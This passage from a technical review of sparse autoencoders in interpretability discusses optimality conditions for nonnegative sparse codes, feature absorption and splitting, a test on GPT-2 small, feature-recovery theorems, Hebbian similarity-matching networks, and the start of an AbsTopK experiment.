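- The new element is longer than 1 by about ε · cos θ, where θ is the angle between dᵢ and dⱼ. Shrinking it back to length 1 means raising the weights of feature j, which costs ε · cos θ · mean(cⱼ).
- Wherever feature j fires while feature i is off, the weight of feature i would fall below zero. Adding a constant to all its weights prevents this, and the offset b′ can remove the constant from the reconstruction. The cost is ε times the largest value that cⱼ takes while feature i is off.

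(Both costs and savings leave out the common factor 2λ.) The dictionary can be optimal only if the change doesn't pay, which means that

(largest cⱼ while i is off) / mean(cⱼ) − 1 ≥ −cos θ

The opposite change, with a negative ε, gives a lower limit of the same form. A feature's normalized value is its weight divided by its mean weight, minus 1, so it is −1 whenever the feature is off. For any pair of features, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest normalized values that one feature takes while the other is off.

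Dorrell's full condition treats all features together:

(−cos θᵢ₁, …, −cos θᵢₘ) lies in the convex hull of the normalized codes of all data points with cᵢ = 0

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between elements i and j. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For a pair of features, it is simply the interval between the two limits.

Suppose that a "dog" feature fires on 20% of tokens and a "labrador" feature on 5%, only when "dog" also fires, and that each fires at a constant strength. The mean weight of "labrador" is 5% of its full strength, so its normalized value is 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the interval shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two elements point in the same direction and are the same element. An optimal dictionary therefore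 can't contain separate features for "dog" and "labrador" that fire in this way.

If we replace "labrador" with a feature that fires on 5% of tokens independently of "dog", such as one for French text, the new feature takes both normalized values, −1 and 19, while "dog" is off. Since −cos θ is always between −1 and 1, every angle meets the condition. For perpendicular elements, mixing some "dog" into "French" would save ε · mean(cⱼ) but add 20 times as much.

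The calculation also shows that sparsity alone rules out nested features like the labrador pair, while nonnegativity widens the range of angles at which unrelated features are stable. If weights could take either sign and the penalty applied to their absolute values, the weight of "dog" could fall below zero wherever "French" fires without it, but this would add the size of the negative weight to the penalty. Because "French" fires with "dog" 20% of the time and without it 80%, the change still doesn't lower the total penalty as long as cos θ is at least −0.6. The labrador pair fails exactly as before.

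### Which features pass

Dorrell identifies several kinds of features that pass. Range-independent features are one kind, and they pass at every angle. Features are range-independent if switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. Only the extremes of the range matter, so two range-independent features may be strongly correlated. For example, "French" and "dog" could occur together most of the time and still pass, provided that each sometimes reaches full strength alone and both are sometimes off at once.

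Mutually exclusive features, such as dog breeds, pass if their elements are perpendicular and some tokens activate none of them. If every token belonged to one of the categories, perpendicular features would fail. For categories with frequencies qⱼ, and some tokens in none of them, the exact condition for each category i is

sum over all other categories j of qⱼ · (1 − cos θᵢⱼ) ≤ 1

The bracketed term is at most 2, so every angle satisfies the condition if the other categories together cover no more than half of the tokens. Breeds that add up to 20% of tokens are well within this limit.

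Dorrell also extends the result to separable data, meaning that each feature fires alone on at least one data point and at least one data point activates no features. If the elements are perpendicular and features fire at their typical strength when alone, the result holds for a feature when the firing frequencies of all other features add up to no more than 1. That sum is the average number of other features active on a token. SAEs commonly have dozens or hundreds of active features per token, so they far exceed this limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the features could still be stable, though separability doesn't guarantee it.

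### Splitting, absorption and opposite pairs

Since "dog" and "labrador" can't both stay as they are, the optimal dictionary has to represent labradors differently. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and a labrador token contains one unit of each. Representing the token with two separate features takes weights that add up to 2, while a single element pointing halfway between the two directions takes a weight of only √2 ≈ 1.41. Using this element for all labrador tokens lowers the average penalty per token from 0.25 to about 0.22 (in units of 2λ), with no loss of accuracy.

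The "dog" feature now fires only on dogs other than labradors, which is called feature absorption. This makes the "dog" and "labrador" features mutually exclusive, so they satisfy the condition. In a larger dictionary, more breeds can get their own features until no general "dog" feature remains, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw this when separate features for digits and letters in base64 replaced a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In Dorrell's account, absorption is a case of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

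So splitting is no evidence against a general concept inside the network, because the objective favours splitting even when the network represents "dog" and "labrador" as two separate directions. After splitting, the labrador element is a blend of those two directions, and the remaining "dog" feature doesn't activate on labradors. Both features could still look interpretable. A reader who saw poodles and terriers among the top examples of the "dog" feature would call it "dog", and the labrador feature is just as easy to name.

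A dictionary too small to include a labrador feature distorts the directions in another way. Dorrell derived a companion condition for concepts left in the reconstruction error. It implies that the "dog" element must include some of the missing labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular.

Features can split beyond the true parts as the dictionary grows. Because the elements have length 1, the weights that exactly rebuild a data point at distance r from the offset b′ must add up to at least r. A single element pointing from the offset to the data point reaches this minimum. With unlimited elements, the best dictionary therefore has one for every ray from the offset on which data lie, apart from points within λ of the offset, which need no active feature. In a small experiment with cross-shaped data, a dictionary of 30 elements ended up using only four, one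 for each arm. Language model activations seldom lie on so few rays, so their features can keep splitting in larger dictionaries.

The same reasoning explains why features can come in opposite pairs. For a quantity that varies along a single line, when λ is small, the penalty is lowest when the offset is the median. If the quantity is zero on 70% of tokens and positive on the rest, the median is zero and one feature can represent every value. If it is zero on only 30% of tokens, the median is positive and the data lie on both sides of it, so a nonnegative code needs two features that point in opposite directions.

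Unlike absorption, the splitting of two-sided concepts such as male and female into two features comes from nonnegativity, since a signed weight could cover both sides with one feature. Zhu and colleagues consider this splitting a defect. In Dorrell's calculation, the change from one feature to two occurs when a quantity is active half the time, which fits other researchers' finding that such pairs occur among frequently active SAE features.

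### A check on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an existing SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On 65,024 tokens of web text from the dataset used in training, about 3,700 features fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 features and 77 million pairs, again with no violations. Dorrell also found no violations among sets of up to 100 features, but checked only a small selection of these sets.

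The same SAE did violate the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One of its features responds to foreign words within English text. On French Wikipedia it fired almost everywhere, so a feature for words like "as" and "like" fired only where this one also fired. Another feature responds to stray spaces in ordinary prose. In Python code it fired on indentation, and everywhere that a feature for islands and beaches in web text fired. Feeding the SAE activations from other layers of GPT-2 produced 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10.

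These failures show that the condition isn't trivially true. But the clean result on the training distribution is weaker than its 77 million pairs make it seem, because the pairwise test depends on a maximum, so a single token can be enough for a pair to pass. If a labrador feature fired just once at full strength on a mention of Labrador in Canada, with "dog" off, the pair would pass at any angle. Almost two thirds of the SAE's features also fired too rarely to meet even the lower cutoff, and these probably include features for concepts as narrow as a dog breed.

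The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. A dictionary that satisfies it may still be far from the best one, since checking small changes can't rule out a much better solution elsewhere. The condition applies to ideal dictionary learning, in which each data point gets its best code, whereas a real SAE is limited to the codes its encoder can compute.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied how this affects the angles between features. A restricted encoder uses the dictionary elements themselves as input weights and has no offset. If two elements have a cosine of 0.8 and both features should fire with weight 1, each feature receives an extra 0.8 from the other and fires with 1.8. Training therefore pushes the elements of features that fire together towards being perpendicular. An offset of −0.8 would correct the error when both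 weights are 1, and adjustable input strengths or separate encoder weights also help the SAE tolerate overlap. Costa and Tolooshams observed these differences between encoders in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. So the angles in a learned dictionary partly depend on the encoder's design, which Dorrell's theory leaves out.

### Theorems about recovering the true features

Dorrell's condition describes what the objective favours, but it doesn't guarantee that the result matches the network's own features. Other theorems start from a set of true features and give conditions under which an SAE recovers them. Costa and Tolooshams note that classical results of this kind typically assume independent codes and dictionary elements with little overlap.

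Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed an SAE without offsets or a sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. They assumed that the true features are nonnegative, that they fire independently with the same distribution, and that no two feature directions are less than 90° apart. They proved that the true features become an optimal solution as the probability of each feature being off approaches 1. If the SAE has exactly as many units as there are features, this is the only optimal solution, apart from reordering the units.

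The proof uses the fact that when features are this rare, an input that contains any feature almost always contains only one. The matching unit responds with the right strength, and every other unit receives a zero or negative input, so its ReLU output is zero.

Active features can interfere with one another. In an example from Cui and colleagues, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. They add up to (0.5, 0.2), which strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would also produce. The SAE returns these second strengths, so the strongest feature no longer ranks first. Cui and colleagues present this as a failure of the SAE, but the information was lost when the network added up the features, and no decomposition of that one vector could recover it.

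Language data are unlikely to meet these assumptions. Individual features may be rare, but dozens or more are active on a typical token, and related features aren't active independently. The restriction on angles is even more severe because, as Dorrell points out, a space has room for at most twice as many directions that satisfy it as it has dimensions. The 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied could therefore represent at most 1,024 such features.

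Sparsity seems to help even where the theorem doesn't apply. Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions, where the angle restriction permits at most 40 features. The sparser they made the features, the fewer features activated a given SAE unit.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require neither independence nor special angles. They replace the loss with an approximation that considers each feature only when it occurs alone. If there are n features, each off with probability at least S, the approximation is wrong by at most

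n² · C · (1 − S)²

where C is the largest possible reconstruction error. Tang and colleagues state this for features that fire on at most one token in n, which means no more than one active feature per token on average. At that limit the formula gives C. Since the loss can't exceed C anyway, this is no real guarantee. The bound becomes useful only if most tokens activate no feature at all, which is even further from language than Cui and colleagues' setting appears at first sight.

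Under the approximate loss, perfect reconstruction doesn't imply recovery. If the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together, elements along the edges of the widened wedge, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), still rebuild both exactly with nonnegative codes. Dorrell, who cites the paper under an earlier title, summarizes it as showing that only true recovery minimizes the loss, but the current version proves otherwise. The ambiguity arises partly because the analysed loss contains no sparsity penalty. In this example, such a penalty would be 2.24 times as large for the wrong dictionary as for the true one, and a TopK encoder limited to one active feature couldn't rebuild either true feature exactly from the wrong dictionary.

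Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each off 99% of the time. About ten features were active per data point, ten times what their theorem allows. They counted a feature as recovered if an encoder direction had a similarity above 0.95 with the true direction. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, with average best similarities of 0.205 and 0.237. This measure may understate how well they did, because a good encoder direction needn't equal its dictionary element. Still, the results show that nonnegative, sparse SAEs can differ greatly in how many features they recover.

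Tang and colleagues disagree with Dorrell about the cause of absorption. They prove that training can get stuck at many points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. At some of these points, one unit responds to border collies while another responds to all other dog breeds. If this is why absorption happens, better training methods might avoid it. According to Dorrell, better training would lead to absorption, because a dictionary with absorption has a lower loss than one without it.

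Dorrell's explanation fits the labrador example better, where the reduction from 0.25 to 0.22 follows from arithmetic. In Tang and colleagues' model, the breeds are the true features and "dog" is a unit that responds to several of them, so the model doesn't cover a network that represents both "dog" and "labrador". Both mechanisms could operate in practice, but removing the sticking points wouldn't remove the incentive.

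### Limiting energy instead of counting features

Nonnegativity does matter most in another group of results. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) considered neurons whose activity is a weighted sum of independent quantities plus an offset. Their activity can't be negative, and they should use as little energy as possible, measured as average squared activity.

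Take two quantities e₁ and e₂ that each vary between −a and a. If one neuron carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and another carries 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, each needs an offset of 1.4a to stay nonnegative. The offsets add 2 × (1.4a)² = 3.92a² to the energy. If one neuron carries e₁ and the other carries e₂, each needs an offset of only a, and the offsets add 2a². The rest of the energy is the same in both cases. Whittington and colleagues proved in general that, for a fixed total variance across the neurons, energy is lowest when each neuron carries at most one quantity.

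They attribute the effect to nonnegativity and not to sparsity, because a sparsity constraint failed to separate the quantities in their simulations. The apparent contradiction with Dorrell's results comes from a difference in the data. The simulated quantities were uniformly distributed and hardly ever zero, so a penalty that rewards zeros can't be expected to find them. Which constraint separates the underlying components therefore depends on whether those components are themselves sparse.

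A correction to the paper also limits its theorem for mixed input data to cases where the neurons' activity is a linear function of the quantities. The team found a nonlinear code that mixes quantities, rebuilds the data exactly and uses half the energy. An SAE's code is generally not a linear function of the quantities either.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that independence isn't necessary either. If two quantities need offsets b₁ and b₂ when separate neurons carry them, a neuron that adds them needs b₁ + b₂ when both can reach their minimum at the same time, and (b₁ + b₂)² is larger than b₁² + b₂². If the two minima never coincide in the data, a smaller offset is enough, and mixing may use less energy. Whether neurons mix the quantities therefore depends mainly on whether the extreme combinations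 occur. In one of the paper's experiments, removing a single data point caused neurons that had each carried one quantity to mix them.

The exact test also depends on correlations, and "dog" and "labrador" fail it. Two quantities must mix if the product of the squared distances from their means to their minima is less than their squared covariance. Here the squared distances are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.05² = 0.0025, so their product is 0.0001. The covariance is 0.04, and its square, 0.0016, is larger than that product. Nested concepts are thus a problem for energy limits as well as for sparsity penalties.

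This theorem requires more neurons than quantities, and a decoder that can recover every quantity exactly by a weighted sum. These conditions exclude superposition, which SAEs are supposed to resolve, so we can't use the theorem to show that an SAE recovers the features of a language model. It is more relevant to why individual neurons might be interpretable without an SAE.

Some concepts in language fit the idea of range independence and others don't. Topics combine freely with languages and writing styles, since there are texts about dogs in French and in English, formal and informal. But a breed determines the species, and a word determines its first letter. The theory best supports features for concepts that combine freely, or for narrow categories that exclude one another. Support is weakest for broad concepts with many named special cases, such as "starts with S", a feature that researchers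 found failing to fire on "short".

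## Theory: how local Hebbian rules can solve the same problem

Dorrell's condition holds for any dictionary and codes that minimize the SAE loss, so it would also hold for a Hebbian network that minimized that loss. Whether a network can do this with local rules depends on how much of the gradient is available at a single connection.

### The dictionary update

Gradient descent changes entry i of dictionary element k in proportion to the unit's activity cₖ times the reconstruction error, or residual, xᵢ − x̂ᵢ, because raising the entry by a small amount ε changes the squared error by about −2ε · cₖ · (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ). This update is the basic Hebbian rule with the residual in place of the input, so it is local if some unit carries the residual.

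*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-layer network. The bottom layer holds the data point, the top layer holds the code, and the middle layer has one unit per coordinate of the data. The middle units first pass the data point up through connections that store the dictionary. The top units set small values to zero and send the resulting code back down through the same connections, which produces a reconstruction of the data point. The middle units subtract this reconstruction from the data point to get the residual. Each connection then changes by the product of the activities at its two ends. Olshausen and Field had proposed a similar circuit with a slower search for the code.

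This network uses each connection in both directions. A brain would probably need two separate connections of equal strength, but both would receive the same update, so they would stay equal if they started equal.

Without the middle layer, the connections have no access to the residual. But Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, consider such an extra layer a poor match for biological circuits.

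The extra layer is unnecessary if only one unit is active. The reconstruction is then cₖdₖ, and the update becomes

Δdₖᵢ = η · cₖ · (xᵢ − cₖ · dₖᵢ)

This update uses only the input, the unit's output and the connection's current weight. If the unit also uses its dictionary element as its input weights, so that cₖ = dₖ · x, the update is Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja proposed in 1982 as a model of a single neuron. The term cₖ · xᵢ is the basic Hebbian rule, and the subtracted term stops the weights from growing without limit. Each update changes the squared length of dₖ by about 2η · cₖ² · (1 − ‖dₖ‖²), so the length grows if it is below 1 and shrinks if it is above 1.

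A single Oja unit converges to the first principal component of zero-mean data. If several units followed Oja's rule on all the data, they would all learn the same component. In a winner-take-all network, each unit learns only from the data points it wins, so different units can learn different patterns.

### The term missing from the encoder

An SAE also has to learn its encoder. If unit k is active, raising Eₖᵢ by ε moves the reconstruction by ε · xᵢ · dₖ, so the squared error falls by about 2ε · xᵢ · dₖ · (x − x̂). The encoder update therefore includes dₖ · (x − x̂), the residual sent back through the decoder to unit k, which is the only term a local rule lacks.

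In the three-layer network, unit k would receive exactly this signal if the middle units sent the residual up to it. But in a deep network, backpropagation has to carry the error through every later layer, each with its own weights and nonlinearity. Gradient descent is therefore much closer to Hebbian learning in an SAE than in a deep network.

The missing term also has a simple interpretation. For elements of length 1, and leaving out the offset b′, it equals

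dₖ · (x − x̂) = dₖ · x − cₖ − (sum over other active features j of (dₖ · dⱼ) · cⱼ)

The final sum is the overlap between feature k and the other active features, which inhibitory connections between the units could supply. If the units inhibit one another until the code minimizes the SAE loss for the current data point, no small change in cₖ can lower the loss. For every active unit, 2 dₖ · (x − x̂) then equals λ, and the encoder update is zero. Training the encoder makes a single pass approximate the result of this competition, so it is unnecessary in a network whose units actually compete.

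However, the competition requires inhibitory connections of strength dₖ · dⱼ. This number depends on all the input weights of both units, so a connection between the two units can't compute it from their activity alone.

### Matching similarities

Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2015), in *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network Derived from Online Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, obtained local inhibitory connections by changing the objective. Their network doesn't minimize a reconstruction error. Instead, it tries to give each pair of data points codes that are as similar as the data points themselves. For data points s and t, the cost is

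(xₛ · xₜ − cₛ · cₜ)², with every code nonnegative

and the network minimizes the sum over all pairs. This is a symmetric form of NMF, in which the matrix of similarities between data points takes the place of the data, and the code appears as both factors. The data can have either sign.

The objective contains no dictionary, but it is closely related to semi-NMF. If X = DC and the dictionary elements are perpendicular and have length 1, the codes have exactly the same inner products as the data. Similarity matching also excludes the widened wedge that made a nonnegative code ambiguous. For example, the data points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an inner product of 0, but with the elements (2, −1) and (−1, 2), their codes are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which have an inner product of 4/9.

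The objective favours sparse codes even without a sparsity penalty. Two nonnegative codes have an inner product of zero only if no unit is active in both. Data points with zero or negative similarity should therefore activate separate groups of units.

To turn the objective into a network, Pehlevan and Chklovskii let the data points arrive one at a time and kept all earlier codes fixed. For a new data point x with code c, the part of the cost that depends on c is

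2 · (sum over earlier s of (cₛ · c)²) − 4 · (sum over earlier s of (xₛ · x) · (cₛ · c))

plus a term for the pair of x with itself, which becomes negligible after many data points. When we multiply out the inner products, the earlier data points appear only in running totals of cₖ · xᵢ (for each unit and input) and of cₖ · cⱼ (for each pair of units). Each connection can keep its own total, because it only needs the activity at its two ends.

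Minimizing the cost over one unit's activity at a time gives

cₖ = max(0, Wₖ · x − (sum over other units j of Mₖⱼ · cⱼ))

Here Nₖ is the running total of cₖ², Wₖᵢ is the total of cₖ · xᵢ divided by Nₖ, and Mₖⱼ is the total of cₖ · cⱼ divided by Nₖ. The units recompute their activities until these settle. The connections then change by

ΔWₖᵢ = (cₖ / Nₖ) · (xᵢ − cₖ · Wₖᵢ)

ΔMₖⱼ = (cₖ / Nₖ) · (cⱼ − cₖ · Mₖⱼ)

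with the new cₖ² already included in Nₖ. Both updates have the form of Oja's rule, with a learning rate that falls as the unit accumulates activity. The update of W is Hebbian. The update of M is anti-Hebbian, because M enters the activity with a minus sign, so units that are often active together come to inhibit each other more strongly.

The weights Wₖ are also the dictionary element that would best reconstruct the data if unit k were the only unit. The Hebbian update is therefore the gradient update with the other units left out of the residual. They influence the update through inhibition instead.

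As an example, take two units with W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (0, 1), M₁₂ = M₂₁ = 0.5 and N₁ = N₂ = 9. The data point (1.5, 1.5) excites each unit by 1.5. Because of the inhibition, both settle at an activity of 1, since 1.5 − 0.5 · 1 = 1. Each N rises to 10, and the updates for unit 1 are

- W₁ = (1, 0) + 0.1 · (1.5 − 1, 1.5 − 0) = (1.05, 0.15)
- M₁₂ = 0.5 + 0.1 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

Unit 2's changes mirror these. If the same data point came again, both units would settle at about 1.16. The inner product of the code with itself would rise from 2 to about 2.7, closer to the data point's inner product with itself, 4.5. If the data point had been (1.5, 0) instead, unit 2 would have stayed at zero and M₁₂ would have fallen.

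### What the network learned

Pehlevan and Chklovskii first gave the network 300 points in the plane, drawn from three separate clusters, and it assigned them to the correct clusters. Over 100 such datasets, its objective value stayed very close to that of a conventional algorithm with access to all the data at once.

They then trained a network of 256 units on 50,000 whitened patches of natural images, each 16 × 16 pixels and shown 40 times. The units learned oriented edges much like those of Olshausen and Field, and most were inactive for any given patch.

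In Hoyer's experiments, plain NMF learned round blobs from natural image patches, and it learned edges only when he constrained the sparseness of the code. The network here learned edges without such a constraint. This seems to favour nonnegativity, though the comparison isn't clean, because the network's input weights could have either sign and Hoyer used different preprocessing and a different objective.

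A smaller test used data with two known, independent components, each usually near zero but occasionally taking large values of either sign. A network with up to four units learned the positive and negative directions of both axes. Dorrell's calculation predicts the same opposite pairs for two-sided quantities in an SAE. When Pehlevan and Chklovskii rotated the data, the learned directions rotated too.

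Pehlevan and Chklovskii used this test to explain the edges. Rotating the data leaves all inner products unchanged, so the objective can't single out the original axes merely because they are the original ones. If the network always finds the sparse directions of whitened data, it should also find the sparse components of natural images. K-means clustering provably has this property when the components are independent and sparse, but they could show it for their network only in simulations.

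### Recovering known sources

*Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* gives a more direct result about recovering the sources. It adds a layer that whitens the data before similarity matching. The whitened data are a rotation of the sources, and rotation preserves inner products, so a code equal to the true sources matches all similarities exactly.

This argument assumes that the sources are nonnegative and uncorrelated, and that there are at least as many mixtures as sources. The match can be perfect even if the sources are not fully independent. Showing that no other code matches equally well requires further conditions, such as Plumbley's, that every source must sometimes be close to zero.

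The paper proves that the average update is zero once the network separates the sources, so the correct solution is a resting state of the learning rule. It doesn't prove that the network reaches this solution from a random start, but the network did so in simulations with three to ten sources, each switched off half the time. The learned connections matched the predicted ones almost perfectly, and the network recovered the sources at least as well as four other online algorithms.

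Inhibition remains even between units that carry unrelated sources. Its predicted strength is the product of the two sources' means divided by the mean square of one of them, or 0.375 for the simulated sources. So an inhibitory connection in such a network doesn't show that two features are correlated. Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2020) treat the same problem with one layer in *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis*.

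The assumption that sources are uncorrelated often fails for real data. *Biologically-Plausible Determinant Maximization Neural Networks for Blind Separation of Correlated Sources* (Bozkurt, Pehlevan and Erdogan, 2022) replaces it with a version of the sufficiently scattered condition. The network has to be designed for the region in which the sources lie, such as all nonnegative codes that sum to at most 1. It keeps its outputs inside this region while spreading them out as far as possible.

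The measure of spread is the determinant of the outputs' correlation matrix. For two outputs it is

mean(c₁²) · mean(c₂²) − mean(c₁ · c₂)²

which is large when both outputs are strong and seldom active together. If the sources are sufficiently scattered in the region, only the correct sources, up to order and scale, reach the maximum. Bozkurt and colleagues rewrote this objective as two stages of similarity matching, so the connections again follow Hebbian and anti-Hebbian rules.

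For nonnegative sparse sources, each resulting output unit applies a ReLU to its input minus a threshold, much like a unit in an SAE. The SAE's threshold is learned in training and stays the same for every data point, whereas in this network an extra inhibitory neuron sums the outputs and raises a shared threshold until the total no longer exceeds 1.

On artificial sources, Bozkurt and colleagues found that their network kept working as the correlation between the sources rose to 0.6, while nonnegative similarity matching and ICA got noticeably worse. When they mixed three colour photographs with pairwise correlations between 0.07 and 0.33, the ratio of signal to interference and noise was 27.49 decibels for their network, 17.45 for nonnegative similarity matching and 13.92 for ICA. A 10-decibel gap is a tenfold difference in this ratio. However, their network is slow to simulate and needs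 careful tuning.

*Correlative Information Maximization Based Biologically Plausible Neural Networks for Correlated Source Separation* (2022) has the same goal but doesn't use similarity matching, so local rules don't depend on that objective.

All these networks still need at least as many dimensions as features. Arora and colleagues proved a theorem without this requirement for the three-layer network, using a slightly simpler update that multiplies the residual by the sign of a unit's activity instead of the activity itself. The network computes the match dₖ · x between each element and the data point and keeps only values above a threshold, without training a separate encoder.

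Arora and colleagues assume that the true dictionary elements overlap little, with inner products of at most μ/√n in n dimensions. The number of dictionary elements can exceed n by a constant factor. The active coefficients must average zero, vary independently and never be close to zero. The initial estimate of the dictionary must also be close to the true one. The estimate's error then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is about √(k/n), where k is the number of active features.

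The limit on k is a small constant times √n/(μ · log n). For the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, √n/log n is less than 4, but SAEs typically have dozens of active features. Arora and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable starting point, but its neural implementation is more complicated.

| | Similarity matching after whitening | Determinant maximization | Thresholded sparse coding |
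|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the code | nonnegative | depends on the chosen region | either sign, averaging zero |
| Correlated features | no | yes, if sufficiently scattered | no |
| Condition on the dictionary | full rank | full rank | little overlap between elements |
| More features than dimensions | no | no | yes |
| What the theory guarantees | true sources are a resting state | true sources are the best solution | convergence from a close start |

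Arora and colleagues assume that the coefficients average zero, which rules out nonnegative coefficients unless all are zero. Their proof is therefore further evidence that sparsity can identify components without nonnegativity. Because of the same assumption, none of these guarantees covers the case that matters for SAEs, a nonnegative code with more features than dimensions.

### Prototypes

Local learning doesn't always produce parts. In a winner-take-all network in which the winner's activity is always 1, the update for the winning unit is

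Δdₖ = η · (x − dₖ)

This moves the unit towards the average of the data points it wins, as in k-means clustering. That average is a prototype, a typical example of a whole data point.

Each of the 256 figures in the Swimmer dataset has a torso and four limbs, and each limb can be in one of four positions. A code with several active units can therefore describe every figure using parts for the torso and the 16 limb positions. If only one unit can be active, that unit has to represent the whole figure. Perfect reconstruction then takes 256 units, one per figure, and a smaller network learns blurred averages of several figures.

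The prototypes come from allowing only one active feature, so gradient descent would have the same problem. A TopK SAE with that limit must also rebuild each data point from a single element, so it would learn whole figures.

Prototypes can coincide with parts if the data rarely contain more than one strong component at a time. This is why k-means can find edges in whitened image patches. Sparse data lie mostly near the axes, so the cluster centres end up there. Pehlevan and Chklovskii's review reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a simple classifier reached 80.42% accuracy with features from a similarity-matching network and 79.60% with features from k-means. Prototype learning was almost as useful for this task, though accuracy is weak evidence of whether the features are parts.

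*Kernel similarity matching with Hebbian neural networks* (2022) reports that Hebbian networks can also learn input weights that look like a blend of whole digits and more complicated combinations of digits. In the version that uses ordinary inner products, linear approximations to the units' responses look like fine-grained patterns, not digits, even though the network matches the similarities almost perfectly. A network can therefore minimize the objective well without learning features that a person would recognize.

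### Tiling a continuous range

Some data vary continuously and have no separate parts to find. Photographs of an object on a turntable, for example, vary along a loop of angles. Mathematicians call such a smooth set of points a manifold.

In *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018) proved that for nonnegative similarity matching on symmetric manifolds, such as a circle or a sphere, each unit in the best solution responds only to a small neighbourhood. Together the neighbourhoods cover, or tile, the manifold. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus behave similarly, each firing when the animal is in a particular location.

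The version of the objective in their proof adds up

(α − xₛ · xₜ) · (cₛ · cₜ)

over all pairs, where α is a threshold and no code can be longer than 1. If two data points are more similar than α, overlapping codes lower the cost. If they are less similar, overlap raises it. A unit that responded all around a circle would give dissimilar points overlapping codes, so each unit specializes in an arc. Neighbouring arcs overlap. With infinitely many units, the response along each arc follows the top of a cosine curve and is zero elsewhere.

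*A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) demonstrates this with 71 images of a shoe, rotated in steps of 5°. A network of 100 units learned features that each respond near a particular angle, so the units divide up the angles rather than parts of the shoe such as the heel, sole and laces.

*A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) illustrates tiling on two spiral arcs. Units overlap along each arc but not across the gap between them, so the code still separates the two arcs.

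A unit for "shoe at about 30°" is easy to name, so it would probably do well in an interpretability test. But the images vary only in angle, which is continuous, and the number of units that represent it depends on the size of the network. So no particular set of these units can be the true components of the data.

SAEs also tile, which suggests that Hebbian learning isn't the cause of tiling. Dorrell's analysis supports this. If data lie on a circle around the offset, every point is on its own ray, so any finite dictionary has to divide the circle among its elements. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) attributes several known problems with SAE features partly to tiling.

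### How much depends on the learning rule

If the objective and the data determine the features, changing the objective should change the features even when the learning rule stays the same. Pehlevan and Chklovskii's review describes such a test. If the units are linear and can have negative activity, similarity matching with Hebbian and anti-Hebbian updates finds the same subspace as PCA. With a ReLU on each unit and the same updates, the network learns edges from whitened image patches. The linear network would not favor edges in these patches, because every direction has the same variance after whitening.

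The features learned by nonnegative similarity matching also depend on the data. It finds clusters in clustered data, edges in natural images, and localized units that tile a manifold when the data lie on one. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) likewise obtains localized units from points on rings and on a rabbit-shaped outline, and tests its approach on feature learning.

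Conversely, a different learning rule should give similar features if it minimizes the same objective. The evidence for this is weaker. In the clustering test, the Hebbian network and the conventional algorithm reached almost the same loss, but equal losses don't guarantee equal features. The objective is useful even without Hebbian learning. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* applies symmetric nonnegative factorization to the similarities between images in vision models to obtain dimensions that people can interpret.

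Different learning rules could still produce different features in practice, even with the same objective and data. These objectives can have several local optima, and Pehlevan and Chklovskii acknowledge that most of their online algorithms have not been proven to converge to the global optimum.

Locality also limits the choice of objective. The Hebbian and anti-Hebbian updates are gradient steps on the similarity-matching cost, not on the SAE loss, and the two objectives lead to different codes for overlapping features. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and never occur together. An SAE can give each its own unit, with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Similarity matching requires the codes to have an inner product of 0.8, like the data, so at least one unit must respond to both features.

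Whitening can remove this overlap by making the two directions perpendicular, but only if there are no more features than dimensions. Superposition means there are more features than dimensions, so some features must still overlap. A similarity-matching network might then learn mixed features where an SAE learns separate ones, even though both use sparse, nonnegative codes.

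## Experiments: changing the nonnegativity constraint

If nonnegative codes make SAE features interpretable, features should become harder to interpret when weights can also be negative. Zhu and colleagues expected the opposite, because they saw splitting two-sided concepts, such as male and female, into separate features as a defect that negative weights would fix.

### Allowing negative weights

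Zhu and colleagues changed one step of the TopK encoder. Their variant, AbsTopK, keeps the k values furthest from zero, with their signs, instead of the k largest values. If the encoder computes 3, −5, 1 and 2, and k is 2, the TopK code is (3, 0, 0, 2) and the AbsTopK code is (3, −5, 0, 0).

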